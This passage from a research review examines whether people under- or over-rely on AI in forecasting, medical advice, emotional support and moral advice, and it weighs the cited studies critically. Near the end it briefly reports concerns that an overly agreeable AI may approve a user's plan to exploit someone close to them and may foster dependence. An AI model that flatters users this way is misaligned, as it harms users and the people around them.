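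On objective tasks too, people's preference for a model depends on which human it is compared with. Logg and colleagues asked people whose estimate of a US state's airline traffic should determine their bonus. A statistical model was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when it was their own.

The identity of the human can't be the whole explanation, because describing the task differently was enough to lower reliance in the stock-index experiment. The tasks in the experiments by Logg and colleagues may have looked more objective than their topics suggest. A song's chart position is a public fact about what many people listen to. Participants saw a graph of each song's past positions and, as in the dating experiment, answered with a number. People can think an algorithm predicts the charts well and still doubt that it can predict what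 they would enjoy.

How the researchers measured reliance probably matters less. Ad clicks measure which adviser people choose, while weight of advice measures how much people use advice they have already received. But when Logg and colleagues let people choose whose advice to see on how heavy a stranger was, 75% chose the algorithm's.

This reconciliation is partly conjecture, since none of these experiments varied both the human alternative and how objective the task seemed. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, are better placed to test it.

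It is also unclear whether people in the dating experiment were right to favour the algorithm. The descriptions of Julia and Mike differed only in their pronouns, so there were no real preferences to predict and no way to tell whether following the advice helped.

### Does AI lack judgement?

Forecasting is a good test of whether AI has judgement. No formula determines whether a government will fall or a company will meet its targets, but forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

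*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025. An accurate view of AI's judgement from early 2025 would now be out of date.

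The usual rule is to give an equally accurate adviser half the weight, and it still holds if the bots' errors are correlated with the professionals'. But a team's pooled forecast is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so a professional working alone should probably give the bots' pooled forecast more than half the weight, and an amateur should give it even more.

Experts may be reluctant to follow advice, including advice from algorithms. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make forecasts about business and world politics. The advice was identical, but its stated source varied. The professionals gave little weight to any of it, and when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

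The professionals discounted human advice too, so overconfidence explains their behavior better than a belief about machines. The evidence that discounting advice made them less accurate is also weak, because it comes from only three forecasts. In one of these, the advice gave a 12% chance that a North American or EU government, or the EU itself, would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. This happened two days before the deadline, so ignoring that advice did little to reduce their accuracy.

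Scientists also need judgement to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill they often call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

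AI can now write jokes in addition to predicting who will laugh at them. *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (Toplyn and Amir, 2025) measured audience laughter and found that jokes from an AI joke generator got as much as a professional comedy writer's. The study compared the AI with only one writer, so the result doesn't show how it would do against comedians in general.

The general belief that AI can't decide well when no rule determines the answer is therefore false. It could still be true of particular tasks, and these results don't cover hiring or matchmaking, which Castelo and colleagues give as examples of work people would rather leave to humans. People may be slow to learn from experience whether AI does these two tasks well because, as Logg and colleagues point out, someone who chooses an employee or a partner never sees how the alternative would have turned out.

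## Do people think AI cannot judge their individual case?

Diagnosing an illness, like choosing an employee or a partner, means judging one particular person. Patients may accept that a computer is right about most people but still doubt that it will be right about them. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge studied this worry, called uniqueness neglect, in a series of experiments published in 2019.

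The experiments asked people about medical care from a human or an AI, covering prevention, diagnosis and treatment for problems ranging from stress to skin cancer and heart disease. In about half of the experiments, the researchers told participants that the two providers were equally accurate, so a better track record couldn't explain a preference for the human. According to the summary in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020), people were less likely to use care from an AI than the same care from a human, and they would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round.

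Several results suggest that one cause of resistance is uniqueness neglect, the worry that an AI will overlook a person's particular circumstances. This worry statistically accounted for the resistance, which was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

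The result about other people's care suggests that patients don't just think machines are bad at medicine, because then they shouldn't want one to treat a stranger either, though they may just be less careful about a stranger's treatment. If most patients do think an AI is good enough for everyone except them, many of them must be wrong.

Equal accuracy on average doesn't fully answer the worry, since an AI could still do worse than a doctor on unusual cases. Suppose one patient in ten has an unusual case. The AI is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, and the doctor in 80% and 70%. If everyone uses the AI, 87% get the right diagnosis. If only the patients with unusual cases see the doctor, 88% do. But if half of all patients believe their case is unusual, including everyone whose case is, and they all see the doctor, the figure drops to 84%, which is worse than if everyone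 had used the AI.

### How much accuracy will people give up for a human?

In three of the experiments, participants rated their preference between a human provider and an AI that was equally accurate, slightly better or much better. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) point out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that people preferred the AI once it was more accurate. Average ratings were 4.64 to 5.25 when the AI was slightly better and 5.48 to 5.97 when it was much better.

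Longoni and colleagues reply that they claimed people prefer a better provider less strongly when it is an AI, not that people always reject AI. The data support their claim too. Being human is one advantage that people weigh against others, including accuracy and price.

Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of that advantage. Participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost. A provider's appeal was 29.78 units lower if it was robotic rather than human, while higher accuracy raised it by 26.54. A human was worth about 3.4 percentage points of accuracy if the accuracy figure is for each three-point step, or about 6.7 if it is for the whole six-point range. A patient who cares only about a correct diagnosis is under-relying on AI if they give up that much accuracy to see a human.

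Uniqueness neglect is only one reason people resist medical AI. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people also resist it because they find algorithms hard to understand and wrongly think they understand how doctors decide. The aversion to computer-picked jokes had a similar cause.

### Identical medical advice, different labels

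Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, measured how the labelled source of medical advice affects people's perception of it. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers attributed them to a physician, an AI or a physician working with AI. The last label was accurate because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them.

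In the first study, 1,050 people rated advice as more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) when it was labeled as coming from a physician rather than from AI. The d value is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. These effects are small. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the physician group would rate the advice as more reliable than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

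The label made no detectable difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, so they weren't simply rating it lower on everything because they disliked AI.

A second study, with 1,230 people in the UK, replicated these results and found that people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI was involved (d ≥ 0.31). Yet 18.5% of the AI group saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, about the same as the 19.3% in the physician group.

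Reis and colleagues suggest that uniqueness neglect may explain the label effect. But their participants read other people's questions, and in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, resistance to AI disappeared when the care was for someone else. The lower empathy ratings fit better with a belief that AI doesn't care about patients.

The two sets of experiments also seem to disagree about whether a doctor's involvement helps. In the study by Reis and colleagues, advice from a physician and an AI together did no better than advice from an AI alone. The results may differ because of who appeared to be in charge. Longoni and colleagues described an AI that supported a doctor's decision, whereas the label in Reis and colleagues' second study described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised.

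More recent evidence suggests that having a doctor present does help. NEJM Clinician describes a study in which 3,000 US adults imagined that an AI had diagnosed their rash and compared two versions of the visit. People were more likely to trust and choose the AI if a clinician was present, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. Better AI performance and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration also increased their trust.

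### When do people prefer AI?

Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants in *AI aversion or appreciation*. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they think the AI is more capable and that the task doesn't need personalization. People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

A group of coders, not the participants in the original studies, rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the context called for personalization, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Predicting a product's sales met both conditions because AI seemed capable and the task didn't seem personal. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films met only the first, because those tasks did seem personal. Running an experiment with human participants didn't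 meet the first, because AI didn't seem capable of it.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* gives results for all four combinations. The table shows them with eight outliers removed. The number of effect sizes is in brackets, and negative results mean that people preferred humans.

| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 (106) | −0.43 (27) |
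| AI seems less capable | −0.47 (92) | −0.36 (181) |

The top row fits uniqueness neglect well, since people turned against a capable AI when the task seemed personal. But that row has the least evidence, with 27 effect sizes from 14 samples, and the meta-analysis includes the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, so it cannot independently confirm them. When AI seemed less capable, the need for personalization made little difference. Results also varied widely within each combination. Even in the most favourable one, 80% of new results would be expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67.

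Thirteen coders also rated how emotional each of 93 contexts was, on a scale from 1 to 6. When AI seemed capable, people showed no aversion to using it for emotional tasks (d = 0.18, not clearly different from zero). This is some evidence against Castelo and colleagues' view that people avoid algorithms for tasks that seem to need feeling. The need for feeling is hard to separate from the need for personalization, though, because MIT Sloan says tasks that need personalization may require "human sensitivity".

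The meta-analysis also does not show whether people in the song and dating experiments favoured the algorithm because the alternative was strangers. Qin and colleagues did not test whether it matters who the human is.

*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). The size of this preference varied with the AI's label, the domain, the method and the year. The preference was smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may exaggerate people's resistance to AI.

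An overall average also depends on which tasks researchers choose to study. Given the two figures from Qin and colleagues, the average would be −0.21 if about 38% of the effects came from tasks where people prefer AI. With a different mix of tasks, the same beliefs could produce an average of zero.

The averages are even harder to apply today because the newest studies that Qin and colleagues included are from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Gallup found that Americans have since become somewhat less likely to think AI is worse than people at medical advice. If the framework is right, growing respect for AI's abilities should make people prefer it for impersonal tasks but not for personal ones. People can also now tell a chatbot about their own case and ask follow-up questions, which might make AI seem less impersonal.

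Both meta-analyses pool preferences, so neither shows whether anyone's reliance was mistaken.

### Do people follow medical advice that is wrong?

People can also trust medical AI too much. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 300 people in total. Participants read answers to medical questions, some by doctors on a telemedicine site and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians had sorted the AI's answers into more and less accurate ones.

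In the first experiment, people could not tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. In the second, which didn't reveal the source, they judged 87% of the less accurate AI answers to be valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to follow the advice. The average ratings were 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for less accurate ones, but these differences were not statistically significant.

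So people didn't adjust much for accuracy, but they didn't know that an AI had written the answers, so the results don't show that they trusted the answers for that reason. They were also imagining someone else's problem and saying what they intended to do. The sorting may also have been biased against the AI, because the physicians knew which answers came from it. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, there was no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'.

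Whether advice seems intuitive may matter about as much as who gives it. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to follow advice from a human nurse than from AI. Whatever the source, they also rated intuitive advice as more credible than counterintuitive advice (an average of 3.46 versus 3.12), even though good medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive.

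Making an AI's answers more personal can also increase trust. For *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues interviewed 24 people who used either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, to decide whether someone needed care. One ChatGPT user found its answer generic and objected, "But I already described my symptoms in the beginning". Another found it trustworthy because it kept referring to the details they had given. Repeating those details suggests that an AI has used what the user said, but doesn't show that its conclusion is right.

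Kopka and colleagues also ran a trial that recorded whether people's decisions were correct. Six hundred people read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from one of the two systems and chose again. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so people would probably have done better by always following its advice.

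The paper reports that people who were initially wrong switched to Ada's correct advice 37% of the time, and those who were initially right resisted its wrong advice 72% of the time. These rates suggest under-reliance, but the 37% figure is doubtful. It is based on 170 people who were initially wrong, while the accuracy figures give only about 141.

ChatGPT's advice barely changed people's accuracy, which was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. But it reduced how often they recognised that self-care was enough, from 16.3% of such cases to 8.1%.

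Doctors also sometimes reject correct AI advice and follow wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology with CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources for its answers. Each physician answered 16 questions before and after seeing CORA's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's correct advice in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

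The two rates are almost the same, but under-reliance led to more wrong answers. The physicians passed up correct advice 61 times and abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice 17 times. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians' final score would have been about five points higher if they had copied it every time.

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have seen support in them because they already found CORA's answer convincing.

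Explanations can mislead people in a similar way. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an AI's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy among 111 novice medical students, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

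Chatbots add another difficulty because their advice depends on what the patient tells them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and less often than the group without them.

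Under-reliance explains only part of this gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so people often left out correct suggestions. But only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those on people's final lists, so people were barely able to pick out the correct ones.

Users also often gave the models too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of what the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of these. In the other 9, the AI couldn't take full account of the individual case because the user never fully described it.

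## Do people turn down emotional support because a machine cannot feel?

A kind message may be worth less if the sender feels nothing, whereas a correct diagnosis is just as useful from a doctor who feels nothing for the patient. When clients of the Indian crisis helpline suspected that they were talking to an AI, the belief they voiced most often was that AI lacks empathy. People also find medical advice less empathetic when they think an AI wrote it. Yet surveys cited in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

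### Choosing between a human and an AI

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether a human or an AI would comfort them, and told them truthfully which had written each reply. In the first of four studies, 152 people read 20 short descriptions of suffering and imagined themselves in each. In one description, they go to tell their father how much they care about him and find that he has died in his sleep. After each description, they wrote down three words for how they felt, chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and read and rated a reply from that deck. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT wrote the others.

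People chose the human deck 57.1% of the time. But they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale that combined how empathetic a reply was with how comforted and cared for it made them feel. They also thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies. This pattern, named the "AI empathy choice paradox", appeared in three further studies.

| Study | Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in rated empathy (7-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (5-point scale) |
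|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Imagined | Crisis responders and other selected writers | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Participants' own | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The third study used human replies that earlier work had selected for quality. The AI's lead in empathy shrank to 0.18 points, and people chose humans somewhat more often. Wenger and colleagues think the better replies may explain the increase, which would mean that quality affects people's choices. But half the situations in this study were happy ones, which may also have mattered.

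The fourth study was the most realistic. People described six situations from their own lives and said whether they wanted a human or an AI to reply to each. They knew they would later receive real replies to two of the situations from the sources they had picked. They still tended to choose humans, and they still found the AI's replies more empathetic and felt more heard by them.

The preference for humans is modest. Someone with no preference would pick the human deck 10 times out of 20, and the average participant in the first study picked it about 11 times. In both the first and the fourth study, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. These figures may understate the preference, because people who face the same two decks 20 times may try both out of curiosity. But participants also had many chances to notice that they liked the AI's replies better, and they still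 chose humans more often. Cameron said in an interview for the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A* (2026) that people who use AI a lot did not tend to choose it more.

The ratings may overstate the AI's lead because each person chose which situations the AI would answer and which a human would answer. If people kept their most painful situations for a human, it would have been harder for the human to reply well.

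### The words and the label

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) avoids this problem by assigning replies at random. Participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either a human or an AI. The researchers labelled each reply as human or AI, sometimes falsely. Because the study included all four combinations of actual and stated source, the researchers could measure the effect of the words separately from the effect of the label.

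People felt more heard when an AI wrote the reply than when a human did, but they felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. These effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt about equally heard by the human and the AI when replies were labelled correctly, as Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

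Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, told APS that a language model can write so well about feelings without having any because it combines what huge numbers of people have written to comfort one another. He said this removes the flaws of any one person's attempt.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues had 556 participants read about someone else's good or bad experience and compare a human's reply with an AI's. In one experiment, the human replies came from five volunteers trained to answer crisis calls for a group of Toronto helplines. Participants who didn't know who had written each reply rated the AI's replies 0.83 points more compassionate on a five-point scale. Among those who did know, the difference was 0.38 points, so labeling the replies cut the AI's lead by more than half.

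This is weaker evidence about crisis work than it may seem. The volunteers were trained for telephone calls, and onlookers found their written replies no more compassionate than those of untrained people whom the researchers had picked for their empathy. The AI was better at writing a short message, which is a small part of what a crisis responder does.

Onlookers who knew who had written each reply judged the AI's reply better 62% of the time. Wenger and colleagues took the replies for their third study from this research, but their participants chose the AI only 38% of the time. The onlookers had read both replies, whereas Wenger's participants chose whom to hear from before seeing either one. They could therefore prefer a human without thinking that the human would write better.

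In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people across nine studies received replies about their own emotional situations. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label (human or AI) varied. People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had written them. If they suspected that the human had used AI, the reply seemed less empathic.

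The AI label lowered ratings most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. A general dislike of AI should have lowered ratings about as much for replies that only showed understanding, so this is the best evidence that people mark AI down because they believe it can't feel. It isn't proof, which would require changing what people believe about an AI's feelings and testing whether the label's effect changed. Wenger and colleagues accept that the preference they found may just be part of a broader aversion to algorithms.

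A label identifying the writer as a machine can also bear on whether a reply is true. "See a doctor if the pain lasts a week" is equally good advice from a human or a machine, but "My heart aches for you" is false if the sender feels nothing. People who discount the sympathy because a machine wrote it are therefore not making the same mistake as people who discount the advice.

### Is it a mistake to prefer a human?

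Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on the studies by Rubin and colleagues, argues that people have good reason to value human empathy more. She first made the case in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) and developed it in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Empathy takes time and emotional effort, and people have a limited supply of both.
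2. Someone who spends them on you shows that you matter to them, which is a sign that they will stay close and help you in future.
3. A machine can produce the same words for anyone without any such effort.
4. So a machine's words aren't a sign that you matter to anyone, however well it writes.

In a talk reported in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), Perry said that AI can discuss emotions and suggest what a person might be feeling, but that it can't share the experience or choose to make the effort.

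People seem to want something from a human besides well-chosen words. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), participants in research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot would have answered at once. This suggests that they wanted more than quick relief.

The effort ratings only partly support Perry's argument. In the studies by Wenger and colleagues, people felt more heard when they thought more effort had gone into a reply, and in two studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. But people also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, which is the opposite of what Perry's argument assumes, and a human reply that looks hasty is a poor sign of care. Participants may have been answering as if the AI were a person.

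Perry's argument also applies better to friends than to the strangers in these experiments. The research assistants had written their replies in advance to an imaginary person, so they made no effort for any particular participant and wouldn't be around to help later. In the fourth study, a stranger wrote to each participant individually, yet people chose humans about as often as before. They may have been following a habit that makes sense with friends and family. In the Social Science Research Institute interview, Cameron said he might accept less empathetic words from someone he knows well, a trade-off these experiments didn't offer.

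Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues answer Perry in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). They leave open whether AI can have empathy and ask whether its words help the recipient. They argue that AI could improve people's lives if it leaves more of them feeling understood and cared for. They point out that people become absorbed in the lives of television characters they know are fictional, and may be able to feel cared for by a chatbot in a similar way. People also get tired of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers and favour their own group, faults the researchers didn't see in ChatGPT when they tried it out.

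*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, another reply to Perry, argues that the value of support doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude to whoever gives it. Some people avoid therapy because they have a low opinion of psychologists, but therapy might still help them.

Inzlicht and Perry agree about most of the evidence but disagree about what empathy is for. Both helped write *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review concluding that AI writes more empathic language, that people rate language as less empathic when they think it came from AI, and that people still prefer human empathy.

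Whether people rely on AI too little for sympathy therefore depends on what they want, which may change from one day to the next. People who want comfort under-rely on AI if they turn down a reply that would comfort them more than the alternative. Turning it down isn't under-reliance if they want someone to care about them, because no AI reply would give them that.

If the aim is comfort, we can use the ratings to estimate roughly how much people lose by preferring a human. In the first study, people chose a human 57.1% of the time and lost about 0.89 points each time, so always choosing the AI would have raised their average rating by about half a point on the seven-point scale. The same calculation gives a loss of about 0.15 points in the fourth study and 0.11 in the third. These estimates assume that the AI would have had the same lead in the situations where people chose a human.

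### Do people underestimate how much AI can comfort them?

People who want comfort may also turn down AI because they wrongly expect that it won't help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they would feel after 15 minutes of an activity, then had them do it. Some talked to a chatbot, some to another participant, and some to a chatbot that the researchers had described as a human. Others watched YouTube or did nothing. The table shows the results from April 2023 on a 100-point scale, where higher numbers mean feeling lonelier and less connected.

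| Activity | Expected loneliness | Actual loneliness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 43.56 | 34.46 | 9.10 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a human | 37.72 | 25.64 | 12.08 |
| Watching YouTube | 45.05 | 36.81 | 8.24 |
| Talking to a human | 36.32 | 32.91 | 3.41 |
| Doing nothing | 61.18 | 63.71 | −2.53 |

People underestimated the chatbot, but probably not mainly because of a belief about machines. They underestimated YouTube almost as much. The largest error came from people who expected to talk to a human and got a chatbot without realising it, so their low expectations can't have come from a belief about AI. But this group includes only the 37% who believed the deception, and they may have had the best conversations.

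A year later, the researchers repeated the test with a better chatbot over seven days. One group predicted that each conversation would reduce their loneliness by 4.37 points on average. Another group had the conversations, and their loneliness fell by 5.91 points. The difference between the predicted and actual reductions wasn't statistically significant on any single day, or in the analysis that allowed for repeated answers from the same people. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the popularity of ChatGPT may have raised expectations.

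Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot doesn't stop people from feeling heard. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.73 points among people who talked to a warm, friendly version and by 2.10 among those who talked to a formal assistant. On a 100-point scale, people rated how heard they felt at 70.63 with the friendly version and 24.85 with the formal one.

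The belief that machines can't feel may even make their support more comforting. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found that people rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.41 on a seven-point scale and AI's at 2.69. But they thought AI much less likely than a human to judge them harshly. In one experiment, 600 people imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them for arriving late, then heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from an AI were less worried about being judged (3.00 versus 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 versus 3.73) than those who thought it came from a coworker.

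By contrast, Rubin and colleagues found that people felt better when they thought a human had replied. The difference may be due to the situations people were in. Someone who has just been told off may be embarrassed and want to avoid another person's opinion, while someone who is grieving may not mind another person knowing how they feel. Neither team tested this explanation. When Raveendhran and Foulk had 448 people exchange messages with a real AI or a real human, people again feared judgement less with the AI, but the two groups did not differ detectably in distress.

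Raveendhran and Foulk also asked people how a conversation compared with what they had expected, on a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". All 499 participants talked to the same chatbot. The average was 71.92 among those who knew it was an AI and 65.49 among those who thought it was a trained helpline worker. Low expectations of AI can explain the gap of about six points, but both groups found the conversation more empathetic than they had expected.

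### Does the comfort last?

Most of these experiments measured how people felt right after reading a message or having a conversation. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which students each day texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted an empathetic chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Texting either partner improved their mood for a while. But only the students who texted a human were less lonely at the end, and those who texted the chatbot were as lonely as those who kept a journal.

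The week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues fits this result better than its title suggests. Participants who talked to a chatbot each day had an average loneliness score of 36.64 before the conversation and 30.74 after it. A control group that only reported its loneliness scored 37.13 on the second day, 34.99 on the third and 33.12 on the fifth. The chatbot users therefore seem to have been about as lonely as the control group by the time of their next conversation. An AI may be a good choice for feeling better this evening, but someone who wants to be less lonely next month has reason to prefer a human, even one who writes worse messages.

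There are also signs of harm among people who use AI for support, though the evidence is less clear. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* describes a study of ChatGPT users in which heavy users felt lonelier and more dependent. AI companionship may make these people worse off, but lonely and unhappy people may also be more likely to seek it.

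Some proposed harms of AI support come from how pleasant it is. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will be disappointed by their friends, and that an AI may approve when a user wants to exploit someone close to them. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told APS that people who take every problem to an agreeable AI may never learn to handle problems themselves. Ratings of how comforting a reply feels can't reveal these harms, and might even be highest when the AI is too agreeable.

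## Do people reject moral advice from AI?

People who ask whether to break a promise want good advice, just as patients do, but they may also want it from someone who knows what guilt feels like. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, members of the public were more likely to say that an AI would need feelings to judge fairly than to do any other task except therapy.

### Who should decide?

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) mostly asked whether machines should make moral decisions at all, not whether to take their advice. In a typical experiment, one group rated how acceptable it was for a human to make a decision, and another group rated the same for a machine. On a five-point scale, people gave 4.33 to a human driver making life-and-death decisions on the road and 2.80 to a self-driving car's program. For parole decisions, they gave 3.42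 to a committee and 1.80 to a computer.

People were averse to computers making moral decisions even when the results were good. In one scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. When the child died, people rated the doctor's role at 2.81 and the computer's at 1.91. In a separate experiment in which he recovered, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71.

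Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to people's perception that machines are less able to think and feel. Participants rated the parole computer's ability to think and plan at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for the committee, and its ability to feel at 1.20, compared with 3.70. Both gaps statistically accounted for part of the aversion. But in the experiment where the child recovered, only the thinking gap clearly accounted for any of it, so the belief that machines can't feel doesn't fully explain the aversion.

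The researchers also tried to make the computer seem more capable of feeling. When it described its emotions in an expressive voice, people's ratings of its ability to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability as a decision-maker hardly changed (2.29 to 2.43). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings also unsettles people. The voice may also not have been convincing enough, since 1.95 is still near the bottom of the scale. People do seem to want whoever makes such decisions to have feelings. In a further experiment about a missile strike, a human officer's acceptability was 3.24 when the description gave him a strong capacity for emotion and 2.76 when it didn't.

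Greater accuracy can outweigh the aversion when people compare a computer directly with a doctor. When both made decisions that turned out well 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% preferred a doctor whose decisions turned out badly five times as often, which is under-reliance if all they wanted was a good outcome for the child. But when each participant rated only one decision-maker, its success rate had no detectable effect on the ratings.

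People also objected much less to a machine that only advised. Out of 100 participants, 4 wanted the computer to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation. Bigman and Gray didn't test nonmoral decisions, so some of the aversion may apply to any important decision.

### The same advice from a human and an AI

Myers and Everett (2025) studied advice directly in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. In the first of their four experiments, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. They then read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI, with the same justification for both.

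People trusted AI advisers less than human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. Each participant saw only human advisers or only AI ones, so these are differences in trust between groups, and nobody chose between a human and an AI.

Trust also depended on the advice. A utilitarian adviser judges actions by their overall consequences, and so may recommend killing one person to save several. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, even after the researchers controlled for how much each participant agreed with the advice. Participants also expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, which summarises all four experiments. People may therefore trust an AI less because of views they only assume it has.

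That assumption may be wrong about today's chatbots. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas. In a case like the crying baby dilemma, doing nothing is the non-utilitarian choice.

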